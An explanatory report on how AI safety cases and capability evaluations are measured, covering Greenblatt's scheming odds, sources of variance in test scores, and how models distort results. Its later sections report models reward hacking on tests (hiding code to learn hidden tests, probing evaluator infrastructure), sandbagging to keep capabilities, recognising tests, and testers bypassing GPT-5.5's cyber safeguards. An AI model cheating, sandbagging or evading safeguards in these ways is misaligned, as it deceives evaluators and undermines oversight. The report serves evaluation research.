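OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, the limit was higher, at about 1 in 35,000. The team sampled about 700,000 replies, enough by the 3/*n* rule to rule out anything more common than about 1 in 233,000. But its auditors might miss a behaviour that appeared only a few times, so the team assumed it would need at least ten examples, and allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour at once. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million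 conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in a sample of a million.

Outsiders can use a rougher version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common.

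### Greenblatt's odds

The numbers are much harder to reach when the harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that AI companies probably won't make "high-assurance" safety cases, by which he means thorough, auditable arguments that a company's AI carries a total existential risk of less than about 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance that companies would manage such safety cases at less than 20% if, within four years, a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work.

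Part of his argument concerns scheming, in which a model hides bad aims until it can act on them. Greenblatt would still give scheming a probability of about 3% even if all the evidence from a model's design, behaviour and related experiments were favourable, and he thought evidence that good was only about 15% likely. To get from 3% (odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031) to 0.25% (odds of 0.0025), the developer would need further evidence strong enough to cut the odds by a factor of about 12.3 (Greenblatt says 13). The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and limits.

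| Probability of scheming after the evidence | Factor needed for 0.25% | Factor needed for 1% | Factor needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 25 | 4.8 |
| 3% | 12.3 | 3.1 | Already below |
| 0.75% | 3.0 | Already below | Already below |

A developer could also leave the probability of scheming at 3% and argue that its controls would stop a scheming model from causing a catastrophe at least 11 times out of 12. Greenblatt thought there was a 40% chance that a company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction this way and stay competitive. A tenfold reduction would still leave a risk of 0.3%, above the 0.25% limit. That limit also has to cover every other route to catastrophe, including theft of the model and misuse by the company's own staff. Greenblatt argued that preventing theft would require security good enough to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable governments,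 and that no company was likely to have it in time.

He considered several replies. Earlier AI systems might speed up safety research, and on optimistic assumptions he allowed for about six extra years' worth of work. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need a safety case themselves. Governments could require high-assurance cases from everyone, but he thought this unlikely without clear evidence of danger. A company could also adopt a looser limit. With a 5% limit, scheming would no longer be an obstacle in the favourable case, but theft would, and he doubted that a company would stop if it failed to meet the limit. He didn't think a relatively responsible company should always stop, since it would lose the chance to reduce the risk from its competitors. He acknowledged that the leaders of less responsible companies would reason in the same way.

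The weakest part of the argument is the starting probability, which is one expert's judgement. Greenblatt says other well-regarded researchers might be two to four times more optimistic than he is but still couldn't rule out scheming. Someone four times more optimistic would start from about 0.75% in the favourable case and would need only a threefold reduction. Greenblatt estimates that a company has about a 75% chance of being able to achieve a fourfold reduction through control. So a reader could accept his reasoning about evidence and still conclude that a high-assurance case against scheming is feasible, if the evidence turned out well. His argument about theft doesn't depend on this probability and is harder to answer.

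Greenblatt concluded that researchers should put less effort into tests that matter only if they show a model is safe, and more into analysing risk in ways that could produce convincing evidence of danger. Anthropic's sabotage report is closer to what he recommends than a high-assurance case would be.

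## Why the same test gives different scores

Many of the inputs to a risk estimate are test scores, and the same test can give one model quite different scores. Suppose a developer finds that its model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and an outside evaluator reruns the tasks and finds that it solves 17. The difference may be due to chance, or the evaluator may have tested a newer version of the model, worded the instructions better, supplied better tools, allowed more computing time or marked the answers more leniently. Researchers have measured each of these effects, and some are large enough to overturn a safety claim.

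### Chance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random among the more likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so its answers should never vary, but in practice they do. One reason is that providers process many customers' requests together in batches, which can slightly change the arithmetic. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeats reasoning tests many times, found that results differed between runs at temperature zero.

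Chance differences between runs can be large on hard tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes gave two openly available models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks from the Intercode benchmark. One model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 39, so a single attempt at about half of the tasks could have either succeeded or failed. *MedicalHarness* (2026) ran 25 combinations of model and harness three times each on 107 medical tasks, and chance differences between runs accounted for 18% of the variation in results.

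The temperature setting also matters, though not for every model. In the institutes' test, one model's average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other model's barely changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that this is because the steadier model had other settings that ruled out unlikely tokens at any temperature. (Their closing summary swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.)

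### A different model under the same name

Companies often keep a model's name when they change the model. Britain's AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The later version may well be better, but two equally capable versions could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

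Some changes are harder to notice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published by the institutes' network, warns that a provider may store the model's numbers at lower precision, limit how much text it can take in, or make a mistake in the software that runs it. Two companies offering the same open model can therefore sell noticeably different products.

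NAAIMES advises evaluators to try a few tasks first, compare the results with published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy. This should catch many faults, but if evaluators look for errors only when their results differ from the developer's, their final results will tend to match the developer's.

### The prompt and the harness

The institutes also tried two alternative prompts that were meant to help. One model's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when it was asked to reason through each problem, and the other model's score fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when the prompt included a worked example. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of the prompt, but the tests were too small to rule out differences of five or six points.

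The harness can affect the result in more ways, because it determines what the model sees, which tools it can use, what happens when a tool fails and when the attempt ends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Researchers often report gains of 2 to 4 points as progress between models. On the 40 hacking tasks, 11 points would be four or five tasks, nearly the whole gap between 12 and 17.

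Other tests have found smaller effects from the harness. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research work, average scores differed by 2 to 3 points between harnesses and by 15 to 24 between models. In *MedicalHarness*, the model accounted for 58% of the variation and the harness for 12%. Another 12% came from particular pairings of the two, and no harness was best for every model. A reader therefore can't correct for a weak harness by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

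When the institutes removed either the Python tool or the command-line tools, performance fell less than one might expect because the models usually found a workaround, such as running Python from the command line. But on Intercode, removing the Python tool raised one model's token use 13-fold and the other's 120-fold. Under a tight token limit, the same change could have made them fail many more tasks.

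### The token budget

AISI measured how the token budget affects performance on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One simulates a company network and the other an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. Operators could get this improvement by spending more money, without any technical skill.

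If the developer's score of 12 hacking tasks rose by the same proportion, the model would solve 19, one fewer than the apprentices. An inability argument with a comfortable margin at 10 million tokens would then have almost none at 100 million.

The gains from a larger token budget vary by subject. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On mathematics and academic questions the gain was about 22%, up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within the standard budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when the model can check its own work. In a hacking task, for example, the model can tell when an attempt has failed and try something else.

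Older or weaker models gain less from a larger token budget. The institutes found that doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes for their two models. One usually gave up early. The other ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a harder hacking benchmark, but it had mostly been repeating failed plans. If a developer keeps a limit that was ample for last year's model, it could therefore miss much of the improvement in this year's.

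UK AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness for some of its comparisons, although it says that this understates what the models can do. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot estimate how long a task must be before they start to fail.

### The grader

Many tests have no answer that a program can check, so evaluators have another model judge the responses. The institutes compared two such judges with human graders on tasks about fraud and leaks of private information. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, when a model started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it but some judges passed it.

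Running the same judges again doesn't reveal this kind of error. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that a panel of three judge models varied very little from run to run. Asking the tested model for new answers added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as having the panel grade again. As with the panel of forecasting models, that consistency doesn't mean the verdicts are right.

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can make one look safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this for attack success rates. In their example, attacks on two systems succeed equally often and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes different kinds of mistake:

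| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge counts as successes | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The measured rate adds the successes that the judge catches to the failures that it miscounts. For System B, that is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards:

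true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This gives 50% for both systems. To use it, the evaluator must have people grade a sample of answers from each system, because error rates from one system may not apply to another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. They found that researchers seldom check for such differences.

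### How large a difference has to be

A pass rate *p* on *n* unrelated tasks has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the rate the model would achieve over a very large number of similar tasks. For 12 out of 40, it is about 7 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side of 30% gives a range of about 16% to 44%, or 6 to 18 tasks. The evaluator's 17 is within that range, so chance alone could explain the disagreement with the developer.

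Suppose that one model passes 62% of 100 tasks and another passes 55% of a different 100 tasks of the same kind. Their standard errors are 4.9 and 5.0 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 7.0 points. The gap of 7 points is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by this much or more about 31% of the time.

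Analysts usually call a gap real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the measured gap would fall below the line half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all. The number of tasks needed in each run is then

*n* = 2.8² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 770

With 100 tasks per run, a real gap of 7 points would be statistically significant about 17% of the time. Reliably detecting a gap of 3 points would take more than 4,000 tasks per run.

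Scores vary more between runs when tasks are related. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 programs with five variants each, and a model that breaks into one variant usually breaks into the others. The variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 3. The 100 tasks then provide as much information as about 33 unrelated ones, and the evaluator would need about 2,300 tasks per run to detect the gap of 7 points.

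Extra attempts at the same tasks reduce the standard error only up to a point. Suppose that half of the variance in the 62% score comes from differences between tasks and half from luck within each task. Five attempts at every task would cut the standard error from 4.9 to 3.8 points, and ten would cut it to 3.6. More attempts could never bring it below 3.4, because the evaluator would still have only 100 tasks. The institutes also found little benefit from running ten attempts instead of five.

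That limit applies only if the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks. The US standards agency NIST draws this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all questions like them. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models could differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a significant difference in generalised accuracy. A safety case nearly always needs generalised accuracy, because attackers won't choose their targets from the benchmark.

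An evaluator can often save a lot of work by comparing both models task by task on the same tasks. Suppose that on 100 shared tasks the first model solves 8 that the second misses, the second solves 1 that the first misses, and they agree on the rest. The scores could still be 62% and 55%, but the standard error of the difference falls from 7.0 points to 2.9. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. At this level of agreement, about 140 shared tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Pairing helps less when results vary a lot between attempts, as they did on Intercode, because the models then disagree on many more tasks by chance. It also requires a result for each task, and many published reports give only the total.

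All these calculations assume that uncertainty comes only from the tasks and luck. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the choice of prompt, judge and temperature adds variance that more test questions do not reduce. Suppose two teams each write their own prompt, and the choice of prompt typically moves a score by 3 points. With 770 tasks per run, the standard error of the difference would rise from 2.5 points to 4.9, and the gap of 7 points would again be inconclusive. Evaluators would have to run several reasonable prompts and report the spread.

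### Comparisons that measure different things

Larger samples don't make two scores comparable if the scores measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of researchers who reported that their attack on Meta's Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established attack. For each request, the researchers generated 392 responses with their own method and used a scoring model to choose the most harmful one, but generated only one response with the established method. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time, so the new method had a large advantage however good it was.

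Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each harmful request, unchanged, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of requests, at least one response was harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the specialised attacks' success may have come from repetition.

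Some of the requests may also be harmless. One set of 160 requests labeled harmful included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in its political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answered the other nine might score poorly on safety for being helpful.

One proposal is that evaluators first define what they want to measure: which attackers, with what resources, making which requests, and what counts as success. Two scores are comparable only if these definitions match and each test accurately measures what its evaluators defined. A safety case may need both a one-try rate, which describes a casual user, and a best-of-392 rate, which describes a determined one.

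OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about harnesses. It divides the claims that an evaluator might test into three kinds:

| Claim | Suitable harness | Risk with the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have | The model looks less able than it is |
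| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance | The harness causes the difference |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest attack that the expected adversary could mount on a set budget | The result covers only simple attempts |

Measuring the best a model can do conflicts with comparing models on equal terms. To find out what GPT-5.5 can do on long hacking tasks, an evaluator should use compaction, which keeps the important parts of a session when the full record becomes too long to handle easily. OpenAI found that the model does better with it. But an evaluator that tuned the harness separately for each model could no longer tell whether a better score came from the model or the tuning. METR accepts this limit on tuning when it estimates how long a task AI models can complete. It uses the same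 tasks and a small set of standard harnesses, and it retested models when it changed its tasks and software.

To test safeguards, an evaluator has to build the tools an attacker would build. AISI's testers found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every harmful request OpenAI had given them. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a harness that reapplied the workaround automatically throughout a long session. A test that used only typed prompts would have missed how severe such an attack could be. OpenAI adds that testing with too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

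It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model breaks into a system once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs about $1,000. A criminal group could easily afford that, so the 5% success rate alone could make the model seem safer than it is.

The playbook is sensible, though OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline for its models in Codex, which is reasonable because customers use them that way. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. That is harder to justify, because *MedicalHarness* found that the best harness depends on the model, and OpenAI presumably develops Codex with its own models in mind. Using several standard harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, would be fairer.

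### When governments ran the same tests

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. The network runs joint exercises to find out how its members' methods differ. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) describes an earlier exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

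In one half of the exercise, Singapore ran 156 tasks about fraud and private information in each of nine languages, and the other institutes graded the results in the languages they knew. The two models acted safely on about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps, since there was only one run and a gap of 2 percentage points is about three tasks.

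Singapore ran every test, so the disagreements were mostly about grading. Graders differed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some marked doubtful cases as impossible to assess, while others chose pass or fail. One model's pass rate in English is 57% in Canada's part of the report and 60% in France's.

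Translation caused other problems. Some translators changed a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on, so the tool failed. Both models resisted malicious instructions hidden in files better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the safety scores were higher only because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

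In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two hacking benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and 2.5 million tokens, and then each varied different settings. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. The better model solved about 67% of Intercode tasks but 10% of Cybench tasks, though both benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag challenges. A developer could therefore make its model appear harmless by choosing Cybench.

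Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. Another gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. More capable models might have worked around most of these faults, but in an inability argument, failures caused by broken tasks make a model look safer.

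Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a follow-up on agents that leak data during ordinary use, with no attacker. They also looked further at why human and automated graders disagree.

### Software and official guidance

When evaluators write their own testing software, they tend to introduce bugs, and others struggle to rerun the test. Shared frameworks reduce both problems. Institutes in the network use Inspect, from AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore, which send tasks to the model, handle errors and record the results. In the joint exercise, AISI proposed code that would translate each provider's message format into Inspect's. But evaluators still choose the prompt, the budget and the grader, so two teams using Inspect can get very different scores.

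NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to keep the records a reader needs to trace a score, along with the judge's logs, the provider's name and the exact version of the test code. It also asks them to include error bars and have people check a sample of any automated grades. The network finished the guide in July 2026.

The guide recommends that teams that adjust prompts to draw out a model's best performance do so on one set of tasks and report the score on another. Otherwise, they may fit their prompts to quirks of the test. The guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and the rest for the final score. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, that leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score, which would have a standard error of 9 to 11 points. The guide calls this split a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small benchmark should probably save more tasks for the final score.

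The guide builds on a draft that NIST, a US government agency, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. Researchers at Princeton responded that average accuracy is not enough and that NIST should make reliability a separate objective. Reliability matters for safety because a model that fails one time in ten on every request has the same average accuracy as one that always fails on the same tenth of requests, but users can learn to avoid only the second model's failures.

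NIST has also begun to test models itself. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the agency scores every model in the programme with the same metrics on data that it keeps secret, so that developers cannot train on the questions. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

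The NIST practices are voluntary, and the network's guide mostly leaves out agents, the systems for which harness and budget can matter most. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention next. Until then, evaluators who test a model's hacking ability have to assemble their methods from NIST's draft, METR's published protocol and academic papers.

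## When the tested model distorts the measurement

The tested model may distort its score even when evaluators choose good tasks and agree on the result. If a developer leaves the answers to its 40 hacking tasks in a folder the model can open, and the model reads them, it can "solve" all 40. It will do so again for every outside team that reruns the test.

Reward hacking and contamination raise a model's score. In reward hacking, or cheating, the model exploits a weakness in the task or the scoring program to get credit without doing the work. In contamination, the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. Refusals lower the score, as does sandbagging, in which the model underperforms on purpose. Evaluation awareness can raise or lower it, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it otherwise would.

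### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

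*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check.

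METR can locate *h* only if its suite includes tasks that the model fails. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and that METR's estimate of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

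Human completion times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more robust than any single model's horizon, but a safety case for one model needs that model's horizon.

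### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite in June 2026, before the model's release, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

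METR calculated the horizon from the same runs under three rules:

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure in March 2025, according to METR (2026). At that pace, a 24-fold increase would take about 16 months.

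Each rule can bias the estimate. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, perhaps because the shortcut is quicker, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the run out overstates its ability if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are then the ones it found easier. In Sol's case, leaving runs out also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

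METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

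The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than a direct measurement. A trend is a good guide to a typical new model, but evaluators test each model because it may not be typical. OpenAI supplied the other scores, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also have cheated on those.

### How often models cheat

An earlier OpenAI model caused a smaller version of the same problem. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. When METR stopped counting them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

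Britain's AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests and found that every model it examined had tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models, each with 475 runs, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task and probed the testing software for answers. During one task that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure.

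These are minimum rates, because AISI used another model to find the cheating and it may have missed some. Asking the tested models was not a reliable alternative. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that their written reasoning often did not mention it. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more.

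The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI tried Sol on real coding tasks from its own employees, and in about 1 task in 400 the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

Some newer models cheat much less. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios that give a model the chance to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In the same test, Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

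Even a low rate of cheating can affect a time horizon estimate. At 0.8%, a model would cheat in about 11 of the 1,368 runs that METR's suite requires. The five longest tasks account for only 30 runs, so if most of the cheating happened there, it could determine the estimate.

### Known answers and refusals

METR keeps many of its tasks private to prevent contamination, and tests open models only through providers that do not store the data. But the topics are public, as *How to game the METR plot* points out, and only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range where the leading models of 2025 were. A company that trained its model on similar problems, even inadvertently, could raise the model's time horizon without making it much better at other work. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

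Refusals can make a model seem much less capable than it is. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests, but did better than other models on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its overall score is 28%. The 70% figure is closer to what someone could get from the model after defeating its refusals, but it assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the others. Testing a version that rarely refuses avoids this assumption. For example, OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals for AISI's hacking tests.

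### Apollo's sandbagging tests

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to keep its capabilities and better achieve a long-term goal. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* adds that the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. AISI had seen models sandbag when told to, but not spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

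Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model had information that a high score might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. The model answered 99.6% of questions correctly on one task where it had an incentive to score below 50%, and all of them correctly on both versions of another task. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

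GPT-5.5's written reasoning made the result harder to interpret. On the task with the 99.6% score, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, and in 0% of the counterfactual samples, where it had no such reason. This suggests that the incentive itself made the model suspect a test. GPT-5.5 may simply not sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognised that its honesty was being tested.

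According to the published figures, the model got 0.4% of the answers wrong. Even if every error fell in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, it still answered at least 99.2% of those correctly. Its good performance therefore did not depend on suspicion that it put into words, but it could have depended on suspicion that it left out of its reasoning, which a reader of the transcripts cannot see.

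GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5. Apollo Research cautioned, in remarks quoted by Forkast, that Sol might be less aware of tests or that its awareness might be less visible. Forkast favours the explanation that Sol's awareness is less visible because, at the same level of reasoning effort, Sol considered its grading criteria more often than GPT-5.5. That is suggestive, but a model can consider how its work will be graded without suspecting a safety test. In *Scheming research*, Apollo reports that it found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

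### The effect on an inability argument

Reward hacking and contamination make a model look more capable than it is, so leaving them uncorrected is the cautious choice in an inability argument. Correcting for them too harshly could understate the model's capabilities.

Suppose the model solves 12 of the 40 hacking tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails the other 18. If cheating counts as failure, it scores 12 out of 40, or 30%. If the cheating runs are left out, it scores 12 out of 30, or 40%. If cheating counts as success, it scores 22 out of 40, or 55%, which is above the apprentices' average of 20 tasks. If the model had attempted the 10 tasks honestly, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of them. The developer can claim that the model is below the apprentices only if it can show that the model would have failed at least three of those tasks. The simplest way to find out is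 to close the loopholes and run them again.

In a hacking test, cheating may be evidence of danger. A model that breaks into the grading system has shown some hacking ability, and marking that run as a failure discards a result that a cyber safety case needs to cover. METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring software work but would be a poor default for hacking tests.

Refusals and sandbagging do more damage because they make a dangerous model look less capable than it is. An evaluator can count refusals, but a model that sandbags well gets the same score as one that lacks the ability. An inability argument is attractive partly because the developer doesn't have to establish the model's goals. Once a model can sandbag, the developer also has to show that it performed as well as it could, which is a claim about its trustworthiness.

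### What evaluators do about it

METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it finalizes the scores. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but it expects detection to get harder as models improve.

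Cheating that reviewers detect can also be a good sign. METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, since it might have learned to hide them. By that reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% is ambiguous, because either better training or better concealment could produce it.

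OpenAI asks evaluators to report which successes they rejected, why, and how much the result depends on those rejections. It also asks how many samples were affected by refusals. METR's three estimates for Sol are a good example of this kind of reporting. A developer using them in an inability argument should have to explain why the highest one is wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging when they draw out a model's abilities, and to allow a safety margin for uncertainty (Apollo Research, 2026).

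Evaluators are changing the tasks too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With human judges, the model has no scoring program to exploit, though a polished but empty answer could still impress them.

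Anthropic builds test scenarios from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure to make them harder to recognise as tests. It admits that its models may still notice tests more often than its researchers can detect, and plans to keep other lines of argument alongside the tests, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

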